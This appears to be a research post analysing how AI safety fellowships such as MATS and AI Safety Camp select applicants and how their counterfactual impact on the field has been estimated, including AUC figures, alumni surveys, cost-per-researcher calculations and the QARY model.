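A hiring manager often has only a CV, a short form and an interview of an hour or less. According to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), a post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctorate are supposed to spend about 10 minutes on each application. Coding interview results depend partly on luck, because a candidate may have just solved a similar problem. Research taste is especially hard to judge, since almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out ideas and improves with practice.

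Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations team that became METR, contributed her own experience to the post. None of the big technology companies where she applied for internships interviewed her. An AI lab declined to extend her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job instead. Employers who relied on those rejections would have missed someone who went on to lead one of the field's best-known organisations. But people whose rejections were justified are less likely to write about them, so her case doesn't show how often employers make this mistake.

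As a manager, Barnes found hiring hard even with long work trials. She wanted to know how fast candidates would improve, but a trial mostly showed what they could already do. Their performance also seemed to depend on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. Fellowships have a similar problem, because a good fellow may do worse with a busy mentor.

### A researcher looks back at 60 newcomers

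An anonymous senior safety researcher added a rough test of first impressions to the same post. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, including 60 juniors who were already motivated by AI safety. For each one, they guessed how promising the person had seemed at the time and rated how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. Most scores fell between 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale.

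The average rating rose by only 0.05, so the first ratings were neither too high nor too low overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the ratings changed by more than one point and about one in seven changed by more than two. These are large changes, given that most scores lie within three points of each other.

The two people with the highest current ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". An employer who hired only the few most impressive people from those first meetings would probably have missed both. People who had seemed most promising usually stayed promising or slipped a little, while those with low first ratings tended to rise. Noisy judgements produce this pattern because some of the highest and lowest scores are partly due to luck.

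The researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, already knowing how people's careers had gone. That knowledge may have made the two sets of ratings more similar, in which case the real first impressions were even less accurate. Some of the juniors may also have changed in ways nobody could have foreseen. An employer with work samples and references should do better than someone judging from a single meeting.

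### How well do applications predict success at MATS?

MATS has much more data, because it can compare what people submitted with what happened later. In May, MATS (2026) published an unsigned set of analyses, some of which use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant had scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if successful applicants always score higher.

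| Information from the application | Outcome | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined application score | At least one stream ranked the applicant | 1,683 on the Empirical track | 0.82 |
| Combined application score | At least one stream ranked the applicant | 791 who reached the mentors | 0.68 |
| Research-taste test | At least one stream ranked the applicant | 393 who took the test | 0.63 |
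| Coding test | Admission | 499 to 924 in each of three cohorts | 0.70–0.78 |
| Several features together | Later publication | 21 to 87 in each of four cohorts | 0.72–0.78 |

The 0.82 figure is misleadingly high. MATS used the combined score to decide who reached the mentors, so most low scorers had no chance of being ranked. MATS's unsigned analysis, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, calls 0.68 the more honest figure. At 0.68, the score often matched the mentors' choices, but mentors still turned down many high scorers and ranked some lower scorers.

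MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers an exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Streams ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on it and 12% of those who fell below. The results had almost no correlation with the combined score (0.03), so the test seems to measure something different. But many streams had asked for the test, so the results may have influenced their rankings directly. Nobody has yet compared the results with how well fellows did afterwards.

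A ranking is only a mentor's opinion of an applicant. MATS has to check that opinion against what fellows do after they arrive, and its predictions of what they do are much weaker.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the coding test that helped to predict admission did not predict mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. The correlation was −0.11 in winter 2024–25 (57 fellows), −0.18 in summer 2025 (70) and 0.02 in winter 2026 (71). The average across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. MATS's analyst recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, though applicants for winter 2027 still take a coding assessment.

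It would be wrong to conclude that coding ability doesn't matter. MATS rates only the people it admits, most of whom code well, and a correlation shrinks when everyone is similar. If the correlation among all applicants is r, and the spread of scores among those admitted is a fraction u of the original spread, the correlation among those admitted is roughly

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.4 among all applicants would fall to about 0.21 if selection halved the spread of coding scores. Selection can also reverse the relationship. A weak coder usually gets in only by being unusually good at something else, so the weakest coders in a cohort may include some of its best researchers. The result suggests coding scores are little help in choosing among applicants who are already strong. It doesn't show what would happen if MATS admitted people who could hardly code.

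The same problem affects a comparison with an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI run a joint stream that gives applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, which MATS did not design. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between task scores and combined application scores among the 87 people who completed the task, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

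MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicted mentors' ratings of fellows from several features at once, including coding scores, education and, in later cohorts, reviewers' ratings of publications and independence. Together, these features accounted for 8% of the variation in winter 2024–25 (57 fellows), 34% in summer 2025 (67) and 26% in winter 2026 (55). The accompanying text gives the share as less than 25%, which is true only of the winter 2024–25 cohort.

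Even these percentages are probably too high, because a model with many features will fit some of the noise in a small group. On average, k columns of random numbers would explain k/(n − 1) of the variation among n people. The model for the earliest cohort seems to have used five features, so random numbers would have explained about 9%, slightly more than the real features did. The later models seem to have used nine, so random numbers would have explained about 14% in summer 2025 and 17% in winter 2026. Applications do appear to have contained a little useful information in summer 2025.

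The predictions of publication have the same weakness. MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, and one cohort had only 21 fellows. In the two most recent cohorts, the most useful predictor was a good publication record before MATS, which is little help in assessing talented people who have never had a chance to publish.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors rated fellows' skill in the subject, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS, a single overall impression explains 60% to 70% of the variation in all four ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments apparently tends to rate the fellow's commitment highly too. If much of that impression depends on personality or luck with the project, no application could predict it well.

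MATS's analyst concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth precisely is largely guesswork. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts and did not visibly improve when MATS centralised part of its selection, though mentors may have come to expect more. Still, an employer probably can't pick out the strongest researchers by reading applications more carefully.

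### What months of supervised work add

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 about what they look for. The strongest signal was having worked with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had, which employers found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Conventional academic references were of little use because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". But a known safety researcher who has supervised several fellows can compare them with one another.

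Suppose one in five candidates with strong applications would make an excellent researcher. An employer who hires from applications alone gets an excellent researcher 20% of the time. Now suppose every candidate first spends three months with a mentor whose final verdict is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 candidates, the mentor endorses 16 of the 20 excellent ones and, by mistake, 16 of the other 80. An employer who hires only from those 32 gets an excellent researcher 50% of the time.

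These invented numbers illustrate why employers might value a fellowship that teaches nothing. But the 16 excellent researchers were just as good before the trial, and the mentor wrongly turned away four others. Such a fellowship helps the field only if employers would otherwise have hired worse people or nobody.

One small case from MATS suggests that a mentor can see things that an application does not show. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 people who had trained with Neel Nanda failed the central review in summer 2026, but mentors still ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. Nanda may have been right about them or may have preferred people he already knew, and their later work should help to show which.

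Some employers run such trials themselves. But a new hire needs a salary, a supervisor and sometimes a visa, and dismissing someone who gave up another job is unpleasant. A fellowship has an agreed end date, and a funder usually pays for it. It still takes a senior researcher's time, though research managers do part of the work. Several employers can also use the mentor's assessment, whereas a company that runs its own trial has little reason to publish what it learned.

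Frontier AI companies seem to find it worthwhile to try researchers out before hiring them, even though they can afford to hire almost anyone. Anthropic hires more than a third of its fellows, and OpenAI has started its own Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Both companies also get research and publicity from these programmes, so the programmes are only indirect evidence that interviews are inadequate.

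Some of the people Teichman interviewed thought three months was too short. A fellow with a good project and a mentor who answers every question may do excellent work without being able to work independently, and employers often could not tell whether a fellow had that ability. A longer stay helps with this. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for its spring 2024 extension, where they met with mentors less often and so had a better chance to show they could work independently.

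Other employers wanted trials of only four weeks, so they could assess four to five times as many people. This would make sense if fellowships only identified talent, but four weeks is too short to finish most research or learn much from a mentor. Employers who want longer trials are probably hiring for different jobs from those who want shorter ones. An organisation can quickly find out whether someone runs experiments well, but needs much longer to judge whether they can choose a research direction.

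Teichman also suggests that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort and could help fellows whose mentors are less well known. But MATS's ratings suggest that mentors would give similar scores in every category. Specific examples of what the fellow decided, and why, would probably be more useful to an employer than scores.

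Fellowships are of little use for some jobs. Frontier labs employ engineers to build safety measures into their products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman found that the labs mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders cannot learn the work on a fellowship because it happens inside the labs.

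### Applicants who are good at getting in

As a fellowship becomes more prestigious, more people will prepare specifically to get into it. Some will want the stipend or the name on their CV and care little about AI safety. An employer who treats admission as proof of commitment may hire people who lack it.

When MATS began to advertise more widely in 2023, it expected the average applicant to become somewhat weaker, though it had not yet seen a large influx. Its applications now include a test in which people rank the risks from AI. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the score depends on how closely an applicant's ranking matches a reference ranking. The test takes little effort to run, but applicants can easily prepare for it. It may also penalise people who have thought hard about the risks and disagree with MATS, even though mentors should want independent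 judgement.

MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took the research-taste test, about 6%, for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the same as the applicants who exceeded expectations honestly. Streams ranked only three of the 24, so most of those caught did not benefit, but nobody knows how many others MATS failed to catch.

The success of repeat applicants is harder to interpret. MATS found that they did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they were more likely to pass the early stages. They may have become better researchers between applications, or learned how to write an application. Their advantage was much smaller among applicants who reached the mentors, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but it could also mean that the early stages had already removed the weaker first-time applicants.

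Applicants who are not already committed to AI safety can still be good choices. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) points out that they may be less likely to stay in the field, but that the programme makes a bigger difference when they do. Someone who has wanted to work on AI safety for years would probably find a way in without MATS. Selecting strictly for commitment could therefore improve a programme's placement figures while reducing its effect.

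### Many juniors and few people to supervise them

How much this matters depends on whether employers have jobs to fill. Teichman found the same shortage of managers that Ryan Kidd describes. Employers had plenty of promising junior candidates but looked for people who could work almost independently from the start. But some larger organisations had enough senior staff and weren't allowed to add positions.

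Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but does not show how she reached this figure. The total probably includes large part-time programmes such as SPAR, since full-time ones such as MATS are much smaller. It also counts people twice if they do two fellowships in a year.

Even so, it is a large number for such a small field. MATS estimated that the field had only about 500 technical researchers in early 2024. At the growth rate Kidd estimated, about 25% a year, the field would already need 8,000 to 10,000 researchers to add 2,000 to 2,500 positions in a year. Departures also create vacancies, and many fellows return to a degree or another job, but there will probably still be far more fellows than new research jobs.

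Żurek collected posts and documents from roughly the previous three years and reached much the same conclusion as Teichman. Her agreement only weakly supports his conclusion, because she relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, including Teichman's interviews. She had also been involved in AI safety for only four months, and she warned readers about both limitations. MATS has an interest in the result, since it raises money to train people for these jobs. Teichman describes his work as a summary of impressions and doesn't report how many employers held each view.

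### Does a fellow add a researcher or replace one?

If there are more good juniors than jobs, a fellow who gets one may simply displace somebody almost as good. The benefit to the field then depends on how often the job would otherwise have stayed empty. Let v be the value of the fellow's work, r the value of the work the next-best candidate would have done in the same job, and p the chance that the employer would have left it unfilled. The expected gain is

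pv + (1 − p)(v − r)

Suppose the fellow's work is worth 10 units a year and the next-best candidate's is worth 9. The gain from hiring the fellow is 1.9 units if there was a 10% chance that the job would have stayed empty without them, and 5.5 units if the chance was 50%. These figures leave out what the displaced candidate does instead, which could be useful work elsewhere in the field or something unrelated to AI safety.

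Nobody has measured p, but there are hints that it varies a lot between jobs. It is probably low for an ordinary junior position, since many applicants could do the work. It is probably much higher for a job that needs an independent researcher, because Teichman found that employers with nobody to supervise a new hire were unwilling to risk a bad one. Żurek reports that many fellowships also leave places unfilled, even though they often accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

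Employers may be too cautious, given how poorly applications predict performance. Some of the people they reject would have done well, and Żurek thinks the field loses many of them more or less by chance. She suggests that programmes refer strong applicants they had no room for and let them skip the first round elsewhere. This would require few resources and would most help applicants who were rejected because they didn't suit a programme's particular mentors, since MATS found that mentors' preferences vary by stream. For example, interpretability mentors put more weight on mathematics and research skills, while AI control mentors preferred software engineering and soft skills.

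Displacement is also lower when fellows relieve the shortage of supervisors. Each fellow who goes on to supervise others, as Alex Cloud did, makes room for several more. Research managers are particularly hard to find, according to Żurek, and they do not have to be great researchers. A fellow who is an average researcher might therefore add more to the field as a manager, a job few others could do, than in a research job with dozens of qualified applicants.

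### What AI research tools do to the demand for juniors

Most of the hiring managers still wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. But Teichman reports that most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

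They had already seen part of this happen in software engineering. Experienced engineers got much more out of AI agents because they noticed when the code was badly designed and corrected it. Juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. If the same is true of experiments, AI will increase the value of people who can tell when one is pointless and reduce the value of those who can only run them.

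A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had come true. Teichman replied that he had not formally checked, but thought their general direction was right. AI agents have become much more capable since he did the interviews, so the change may come sooner than the hiring managers expected. AI could also learn to choose projects, which would make human taste less valuable, though the models that Baig and colleagues tested had not yet learned to do so.

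The change would make displacement a bigger problem for fellowships that mainly teach people to run experiments. Their alumni would compete with each other, and with AI agents that need no salary, for a shrinking number of jobs. A fellowship that improved its fellows' research taste would become more valuable. Employers could not easily select for taste instead, because it is hard to tell from applications who will do well.

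Organisations may, however, look for people who have already shown good judgement in another field. In autumn 2026, Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required. It said that the ability to frame a research agenda and "judge what is worth doing" increasingly matters most. Residents earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, yet Anthropic still pairs each of them with a mentor and gives them a fixed-term project before any permanent job, much as it does with its fellows.

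## How has counterfactual impact been estimated, and what are the results?

None of the best-known mentored fellowships has published a comparison between its fellows and similar people who did not take part. The available estimates come from alumni's opinions, a commissioned study of AI Safety Camp, and a model whose inputs are mostly guesses. The best guess in the AI Safety Camp study was that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp. MATS has published no equivalent figure, and Ryan Kidd says its main aim is to get people into the field sooner.

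### What an estimate has to answer

A fellowship adds a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the fellow's job. Suppose 30 of every 100 alumni would never have entered the field without MATS. If half of those 30 took jobs that someone just as good would otherwise have filled, the field gained 15 researchers. The same reasoning applies to papers, since another team may publish similar results anyway, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

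Fellows can partly say what they would have done without the programme, but they rarely know who came second for their job. Their employers would know, but no large programme seems to have published what employers say about this. The closest evidence is from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also headhunts, which reported 15 placements in which an organisation was "hiring a candidate who they weren't otherwise exploring". Those employers evidently learned about someone new, but the figure does not show how much worse their next choice would have been.

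### What MATS alumni believe

MATS reports that 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to those roughly 49 people. That would be about 38 people, out of roughly 157 alumni of the first four programmes.

The larger problem is that "possibly" and "probably" mean different things. Almost anyone could say that a paper possibly would not exist without the programme where they wrote it. Let a be the share who chose "probably", and suppose that "probably" means a 75% chance and "possibly" a 25% chance. The expected share of publications that would not have happened is then

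0.75a + 0.25(0.78 − a)

The 78% figure could mean that the programme made the difference for 10 of the 49 people or for 29 of them. The estimate is 59% if all of the 78% chose "probably", 20% if they all chose "possibly", and 39% if they split evenly.

The answers also depend on what each person imagines they would have done without MATS, which they can't check. Someone who pictures another year at a software company will give MATS more credit than someone who pictures a research grant.

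MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had made any outcome worse. Many said no, but a few described downsides. One thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job. Another said the programme had slightly harmed their relationship with their PhD supervisor. A third found the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in the field. One alumnus would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. MATS's percentages leave out these losses, which a full estimate would subtract.

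High satisfaction doesn't show counterfactual impact either, because people can enjoy a programme and learn a lot from it even if they would have got the same job without it. While raising money for the 2026 programmes, Kidd wrote that participants had rated the latest programme 9.4 out of 10 on average. MATS's 2025 survey asked alumni what had helped their careers, but MATS warns that their answers are subjective views and not a controlled estimate.

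### Motivated people and the case for speed

In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that MATS may have had less effect than alumni think. People willing to do months of unpaid research already care a lot about alignment, and they are the most likely to have found another way into the field. If MATS mostly admits people like that, their later careers may be better evidence of how well it selects people than of how well it mentors them. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety courses, has likewise argued that people take those courses because the subject already interests them, so the organisers never find out which later steps the courses caused.

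The argument has some force, but the 30% is better evidence about the stipend than about the rest of the programme. Someone may be willing to work unpaid because a good mentor and a group of colleagues are hard to find elsewhere. The stipend was higher than some fellows needed. Rocket and colleagues write that MATS cut it from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 because of feedback from alumni. But some of the other 70% probably could not have afforded to come without pay.

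Kidd accepts that many fellows would have reached the field eventually. He says MATS tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to pick those who would otherwise fail to get hired, so it deliberately admits the strongest applicants. He also argues that fellows with a better option would take it. MATS does not pay especially well, and a full-time offer from UK AISI, Redwood or METR carries more prestige.

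This is a good reason to think that few fellows had such an offer when they started. But to show that MATS speeds people up, Kidd would also need to know where they would have been six months or a year later without the program. The survey gives only a rough idea of this. According to MATS, 10% of alumni said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% said it had made the publication much better.

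Even if the first group gained a full year and the second gained six months, the average gain across all respondents would be only about two months. At the lowest values that fit the answers, the average would be less than one month. These averages may be too low, because people who thought their paper would not have existed had little reason to report a delay. They also measure only how much sooner papers appeared, and MATS could speed up someone's career without speeding up any particular paper.

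### Tracking people from AI Safety Camp

Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, relied less on participants' opinions and looked up what those people did afterwards. They chose 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth AI Safety Camps, which were all held online and long enough ago for careers to have developed.

Of the 101, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing since, not counting the camp project itself or work that followed directly from it. At most, the camp caused all 21 to start publishing on these topics, but a student about to start a doctorate will usually publish something within a few years anyway.

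Holton and Yagudin therefore removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety because of the camp. The filter is sensible, but it could also exclude experienced researchers who changed subject because of the camp. Attributing the eight career changes to the camp also relies heavily on judgement, because publication records do not show why someone changed direction.

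They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not reply, it was pivotal for 4 of the 249, or 1.6%.

The best guess of 5–10% comes mainly from the career tracking, and Holton gave it a 70% chance of being right. Holton had expected nearly everyone to be on a path to AI safety already, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their research careers to the camp. But because the estimate rests on only eight people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%, even if Holton and Yagudin judged every case correctly.

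### What did each new researcher cost?

The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants. The cost per new researcher is then

annual budget / (100 × share who became researchers because of the camp)

The estimates range from $6,000 to $60,000, and the headline figures are the two middle values, $12,000 and $30,000. Using the highest and lowest shares from the underlying data makes the range much wider.

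| Share who became researchers because of the camp | Cost each with a $60,000 budget | Cost each with a $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 20.8% (21 of 101) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (4 of 249) | $37,400 | $186,800 |

All these figures leave out the time that participants and project leaders give, much of it unpaid. A programme that pays its fellows would therefore look more expensive than one that doesn't, even if both used the same amount of people's time.

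Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on AI safety. They estimated that the fund spends about $53,000 for each year someone spends building skills and about $80,000 for each year of a researcher's work, which makes the camp look cheap by comparison.

In the comments, Kidd objected that money cannot simply replace training, because new researchers need mentors, who are scarce. He said the realistic alternative to MATS was for junior researchers to get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. Holton agreed that programmes for people at different stages complement each other, so their costs per researcher are not directly comparable. An organiser of the camp thought Kidd's alternative was right for MATS but quite wrong for the camp, which many people attend alongside a job.

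Another commenter, who had attended an early camp, pointed out that rejection also harms applicants, mostly those who are unsure whether they belong in the field. None of the estimates includes this harm. It may be small for each person, but MATS turned away about 2,000 people who completed applications for summer 2026.

### How independent was the study?

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb for $10,000. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the investigation, but Yagudin, Leech and two organisers could comment on the report before it came out.

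Leech was also one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. The report counts four such respondents when it calculates the 1.6% but five when it describes them, and with so few, one person noticeably changes the percentage.

One of the organisers later accepted that the conflicts justified some caution about the report. In its favour, the report includes the unflattering 1.6% and shows its working, so readers can redo the calculations with their own assumptions. It is still the most serious attempt to count the researchers that one of these programmes produced. Holton and Yagudin looked for a similar estimate for MATS but found none.

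### Intentions before a course and jobs after it

The organisers of an online introduction to alignment compared what participants had planned when they applied with what they did later. Of the 342 participants, 18 worked roughly full-time on AI safety at the start, and 123 did when the organisers checked again.

Most of the 105 had wanted to work in the field before the course. But 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans, and the organisers believed most of these 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. Twenty out of 342 is 5.8%, close to the bottom of Holton and Yagudin's range.

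This may be a coincidence, since the organisers were judging their own course and the two studies counted different things. Still, both suggest that for every person a programme persuades to enter the field, several others were already heading into it. The share persuaded is probably lower at MATS, which strongly recommends that applicants complete an introductory course first, so many of its fellows had probably chosen the field before they applied. Kidd's emphasis on speed is therefore reasonable, but it also means that estimates of MATS's impact should measure speed.

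### From researchers to research years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) to try to account for differences that a count of researchers ignores, such as that between a professor who starts tomorrow and an engineer who starts in ten years. One QARY is a full year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at their most productive. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

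For each participant, the model calculates

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

Here s is the weight for the person's job and a is their ability. The other terms can change over time:

- h is the amount of research they do.
- r is the relevance of their subject.
- p is their productivity compared with their peak.
- d is the discount for work done later.
- k is the chance that they still work in AI.

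The benefit of a programme is its participants' total with the programme minus their total without it. The job weights are 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student.

The Center for AI Safety gives an example in which $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and anyone who does will work from two years after the programme until year 60. With no discounting, each student is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The example assumes that without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety and produced none. The programme is therefore expected to produce 11.6 QARYs for $200,000, or 58 per $1 million.

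The model's estimate for real research stipends for undergraduates was much higher, at 17 QARYs for $50,000, or 340 per $1 million. The estimate changed greatly with each group of assumptions the modellers added.

| Assumptions included | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 560 |
| Chances of getting each kind of research job | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of the research | 18,000 |
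| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 340 |

Among the other student programmes, a university group scored 140, the Center's own summer course 19, and the Atlas Fellowship, which was for school students, 4.7. Paying a talented scientist directly scored 170. The Center had already discontinued the summer course, and the course's low score is some evidence that the modellers did not favour their own work.

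A QARY can be very different from a calendar year. The $500,000 for the talented scientist buys one year of work, which is worth 84 QARYs in the model. One of the modellers told a reader that they had assumed the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs, which adjustments for discounting and productivity reduce to 84.

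### The counterfactual is one of the guesses

The Center for AI Safety says that most of its model's inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to be consistent. Relevance is the most important and most disputed input. The Center says that two reasonable views of which research matters could produce results for the same programme that differ by a factor of 1,000.

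The model also assumes, rather than estimates, whether a programme changes what people do. The example with ten undergraduates assumes that every future scientist would have done irrelevant research without the programme. If half of them would have worked on adversarial robustness anyway, the result falls from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 29. The model can help show which assumptions matter, but it cannot replace data on what people would have done. It also leaves out displacement.

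### How AI Safety Camp went from 333 to 75

In the comments on the Arb study, Holton tried to put the camp on the same scale. Holton assumed that each new researcher would produce ten QARYs after discounting and would cost $30,000:

10 / $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

A commenter who knew the Center's model raised two objections. The model counts engineers as only a tenth of a scientist, and Holton had treated all the new researchers as scientists. Ten discounted years were also impossible. The model treats research next year as 20% less valuable than research today, so even a career that never ended would be worth only

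1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 5 years

Holton accepted both points and tried again. At this discount rate, ten years of work are worth about 4.5 years done now. Holton guessed that half of the new researchers would become scientists and ignored the engineers, which gave

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1 million

Holton added that the real figure would be lower, because newcomers take time to start. A three-year delay would multiply the result by 0.8³, or about 0.51, reducing it to 38.

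The corrected figure still depends on a cost of $30,000 per researcher. At $6,000 per researcher and with no delay, the camp would produce about 370 QARYs per $1 million, slightly more than the undergraduate stipends. At $60,000 and with a three-year delay, it would produce 19, the same as the discontinued summer course. Holton also assumed average ability and ordinary relevance, so someone who thinks camp alumni work on subjects ten times as relevant would multiply the camp's figures by ten. The exchange corrected two clear mistakes but did not settle whether the camp is better or worse value than the alternatives.

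### What is a head start worth?

The same discount rate can be used to roughly value what Kidd says MATS does. A researcher who starts now and never stops is worth five discounted years, or four if they start a year later. Getting them into the field a year early is therefore worth one discounted year, a fifth as much as recruiting someone who would never have entered it otherwise.

A six-month head start is worth

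5 × (1 − √0.8) ≈ 0.53 years

So speeding up ten people by six months each would be worth about as much as converting one person. A fellowship that converts almost nobody could still do a lot of good if it saves most of its fellows several months.

A higher discount rate makes a head start more valuable relative to a conversion. The Center for AI Safety chose 20% because early researchers have more influence on a small, growing field, and thought 30% was also plausible. At 30%, a one-year head start is worth almost a third of a conversion. But some people think the best safety research will need more advanced models than today's, in which case arriving early matters less.

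MATS could estimate the time saved by comparing how long its fellows and other strong applicants took to get their first safety job. Until somebody makes that comparison, the best evidence is what alumni say about their publications.

### What the programmes have published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, Astra, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program, along with some introductory courses and policy fellowships. The specialist had no stake in any of them, used AI tools to find the claims and then checked each figure on the programme's own pages.

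| What the auditor looked for | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned its counterfactual impact relied on what participants said. But these programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have much of what they would need to compare participants with rejected applicants.

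*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is based on a dataset of LinkedIn profiles that was meant partly to help other researchers, and the post lists simple projects they could do with it. It calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" but says the author could not think of a way to measure it. The dataset includes only people who did a fellowship, so it cannot show what happened to those who did not.

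The auditor thought that the richest programmes tended to share the least information. AI Safety Camp, which had a small budget, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million and advertised that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. MATS is an exception, because it is well funded and publishes more data than most.

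Kidd believed the camp had commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. If he is right, funders were willing to support those programmes without a public assessment.

### Evidence that stays private

Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but has never published the investigations. Coefficient Giving has seen the most evidence and has kept funding MATS, which is a mild sign that it liked what it found. Outsiders cannot tell whether the investigations estimated what would have happened without MATS or only counted its papers and jobs.

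Several people who replied to Kidd wanted the evaluations made public. One noted that a grantmaker tries to choose the best available grants, which is different from measuring what one organisation caused. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal review, but he thought the team would need people who understand both AI safety strategy and statistics, who are hard to hire. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers still disagree about whether it made AI safer, so counting the people who work on it would not show whether a programme had done any good.

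Disagreement about which research matters makes it hard to measure a fellowship's final effect on the danger from AI. It is a much weaker reason not to measure whether fellows get safety jobs sooner than similar applicants, because a good statistician could do that without taking a side.

Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. In the meantime, he answered questions about the program's counterfactual impact by citing the 2024 survey and the statements from the founders of Apollo and Timaeus.

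The audit did lead one organisation to publish more. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI risk, which are closer to a short course than to a mentored fellowship. Soon after the audit appeared, it released an impact assessment it had already written for a funding application. The assessment gives a survey response rate, tries to account for people who did not reply, and includes the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying its alumni, but after running the bootcamps. It has no comparison group yet, but aims to include one for its next cohort.

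## What study would measure the effect properly?

The most practical study would compare the lowest-ranked applicants a fellowship admitted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected, and check how many in each group were working on AI safety 18 months later. Admitting borderline applicants by lottery would give a clearer answer but take years. The programmes already hold most of the data for the first study, yet none of the 17 in the 2026 audit had published one.

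### Using the cutoff as an experiment

The auditor recommends a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. If the cutoff is 70, an applicant who scores 70 gets in and one who scores 69 does not, though they hardly differ. If career outcomes are abruptly better at the cutoff, the programme is the likely cause.

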